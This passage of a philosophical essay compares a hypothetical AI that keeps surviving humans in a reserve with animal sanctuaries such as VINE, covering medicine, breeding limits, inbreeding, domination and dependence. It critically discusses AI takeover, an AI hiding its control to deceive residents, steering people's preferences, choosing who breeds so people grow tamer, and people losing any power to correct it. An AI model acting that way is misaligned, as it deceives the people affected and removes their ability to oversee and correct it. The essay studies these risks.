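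A strict rule against treatments that people do not understand would lead to avoidable deaths. In another of Conitzer's stories, humans may help ants only through actions that the ants would recognise. When a fungus spreads, they lead infected ants away from the colony but may not use an antifungal, and many colonies collapse. VINE's keepers treated CoCo, a cow with pneumonia, by injecting penicillin, although she would not have recognised this as help. They were right to do so, and an AI could be right to cure people by methods that no human doctor understands.

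People already take drugs they cannot explain, but they can ask a second doctor, and regulators check the manufacturer's claims. In a reserve, the AI might employ every doctor and write every textbook. It could preserve some of this protection by telling people what a treatment is likely to do, letting them refuse it, and allowing a few to try it first. The others could then see how it worked before deciding, which a cow cannot do even though she can refuse an injection.

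### A population that has to continue

A sanctuary that doesn't allow breeding can continue indefinitely if farms keep supplying new residents. If farming stopped, the sanctuary would close when its last resident died, and many keepers would be pleased that it was no longer needed. An AI could not count the end of a human reserve as a success. If the last people on Earth lived there and had no children, humanity would be extinct within about 120 years, however well the AI cared for them.

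An AI that wanted humanity to continue would therefore have to allow births, and perhaps limit them. Suppose that a reserve holds 8,000 people and that everyone lives to 80. It needs 100 births a year to stay the same size. If every couple has three children, each generation is one and a half times as large as the last, and after ten generations the population will have grown about 58-fold, to about 460,000. To avoid overcrowding, the reserve would have to grow or the birth rate would have to fall.

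An AI would have much less excuse for sterilising people than a full sanctuary has for castrating a ram. People could lower the birth rate themselves, which sheep cannot do. The AI could probably expand the reserve, whereas a sanctuary may be unable to afford more land. There would also be no rescued people waiting for places, unless others were still living in danger outside.

A small reserve would also have to avoid inbreeding. An idealised population with *N* parents in each generation, who pair at random, is expected to lose 1/(2*N*) of its genetic variation per generation. Over ten generations, that is about 10% with 50 parents and about 0.25% with 2,000. An AI keeping a reserve the size of a village would therefore have a medical reason to influence who has children with whom. Admitting enough people at the start to populate a town would remove almost all of that reason and spare their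 descendants a great deal of control.

A comment under the forum post *Living with AGI how to avoid extinction* argues that controlled, meaningful reproduction may be more stable than suppressing it, even in an "Eden" run by an AI. That is probably true, but stability is the keeper's concern, and it would not protect people's ability to have children if the AI found a drug that made childlessness just as stable.

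The same commenter asks whether, once people no longer think independently or grow, a digital simulation of happy agents might do as well or better. This resembles the displacement argument, because each human birth would use resources that could have supported someone happier. But unlike animals waiting for a sanctuary place, the simulated agents do not exist yet, so a human birth takes nothing from them. The suggestion is really an objection to making people so passive.

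### Choice under a keeper who cannot lose

Yudkowsky and Soares list several ways in which an AI might care about people getting what they want and still ruin their lives. Most of them resemble decisions that sanctuary keepers already face, though the keepers have more ways to notice a mistake. The table's second and third columns are inferences from sanctuaries, not part of the supplement.

| What the AI might do | Nearest case at a sanctuary | What can correct the keeper |
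|---|---|---|
| Grant every wish, without safeguards | Letting a broiler chicken eat as much as she wants | Her weight and lameness |
| Separate people so that they cannot hurt one another | Penning a ram alone because he fights | Trying more space or other companions |
| Govern for ever by the values of the 2020s | Setting one ration and never revising it | A vet or a new keeper who questions it |
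| Steer people towards what the AI prefers | Calming an animal to make him easier to manage | An outsider who asks whom the change serves |
| Count nearly all life forms equally and build a paradise for worms | Spending the whole budget on the most numerous residents | Keepers who know the others as individuals |

Christiano thinks common sense avoids most such outcomes, because people usually try something else when their help is unwelcome. VINE did this when its birds disliked the way staff approached them for health checks. Keepers are less flexible when a resident's wish conflicts with a firm policy, such as when a hen wants to hatch her eggs. So sanctuaries suggest that people in a reserve might have plenty of influence over details but much less over the rules. In Donaldson and Kymlicka's terms, they would have micro-agency without macro-agency.

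Conn summarizes a scenario called "Protector God", in which an AI preserves people's feeling of control and hides so well that many doubt it exists. This would spare them the misery of the Zookeeper scenario. But people can also value actual control, which Truman Burbank lacked in *The Truman Show* even though he felt he had it. If the residents would object on learning the truth, the AI's kindness depends on deceiving them.

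Sparrow writes that "the pets of kind owners are still pets", so his objection applies even if the AI is open about everything and never mistreats anyone. He uses the philosopher Philip Pettit's account of republican liberty, in which anyone able to interfere with others dominates them unless forced to consider their interests as they see them. A good government also interferes, but citizens can contest its decisions and ultimately overthrow it. Sparrow argues that people could do neither to a superintelligence, so it would dominate them however friendly it was.

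He considers an AI designed so that it can never want to harm people. He doubts that anyone could build one, and warns that making its motives permanent might also lock in a mistaken idea of what is good for people. This is a serious practical difficulty, but his claim that an AI that merely never wants to harm people would still dominate them is harder to accept. If its goodwill were completely reliable, people would depend on it without being subject to its whims. No sanctuary keeper is that reliable, and although an AI might be, people could not be certain of it.

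Domination would also affect people differently from hens. Sparrow expects people to flatter the AI, avoid annoying it, and struggle to make plans while they worry about how it will react. A hen may fear a keeper who grabs her, but she doesn't worry that he will change his mind about the sanctuary. A human reserve could be more comfortable than VINE in every material way and still make its residents more anxious.

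### Argument, dependence and repair

People's greatest advantage over sanctuary residents would be their ability to argue. *Epistle to the Successor* (2025), for example, is an open letter asking a future AI to spare humanity and the rest of life on Earth. It argues that wiping people out and recreating them later would probably take a lot of resources, and that the recreated people would trust the AI less. A sanctuary hen can't argue for different rules, so a person has to infer her wishes and speak for her. People in a reserve could elect representatives, write down their objections and correct an AI that misunderstood them.

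How much this would help depends partly on how far the AI's understanding exceeded people's. In Conitzer's last story, humans can offer ants things the ants cannot comprehend, such as travel near the speed of light. A council of humans disagrees about what the ants would want if they understood. Conitzer doubts that the question has an answer, because an ant that understood the offer would no longer be much like an ant. He adds that people could still usefully take part in an AI's decisions if it is only somewhat cleverer than they are. Even with a much cleverer AI, people would remain the best authority on many ordinary matters, such as whether they were lonely or wanted to live somewhere else.

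A keeper may understand that Baldy, VINE's rooster, wants to stay out at night and still refuse to let him. People in a reserve would likewise need more than arguments, such as a power to delay the AI's decisions that the AI could not withdraw. If Sparrow is right about superintelligence, they could never have such a power once the AI was in control, so they would have to settle the matter beforehand.

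Unlike broilers and wool sheep, people have also not been bred to depend on a keeper. At first, many people in a reserve would still know how to farm, build and govern themselves, which would weaken the AI's case for controlling them. That independence might not last. Mercatus Center's *The Big AI Risk We’re Not Talking About* argues that dependence and domestication are much likelier than extinction, and compares people's future with that of the wolves who became dogs. Children who had never seen anyone grow food would rely on the AI much as hens from a laboratory rely on sipper bottles. They might also prefer the reserve because they knew nothing else, like the hens who preferred an outside run to a cage only after they were used to the run.

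Changes in the body would take longer, but an AI that chose who had children could speed them up, even unintentionally. If it favoured calm people because they caused fewer problems, their descendants might become tamer. The AI could then cite their dependence as a reason to keep them. A reserve could counter this by letting people farm and practise medicine themselves, even where the AI would do better, and try living outside for long enough to learn to manage there.

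Sanctuaries also respond to an earlier wrong, and a reserve might not. If an AI took in the survivors of a war among people, it would owe them no repair, though it could still have a duty to rescue them. If people had mistreated AIs, people might owe AIs some repair. But if the AI had killed most of humanity and kept the rest, it would owe more than a typical sanctuary keeper does, because it would have done the harm itself. Nobody can give Autumn the cow her calves back, but an AI that had taken control from people could return some of it, and a comfortable reserve would be a poor substitute for doing so.
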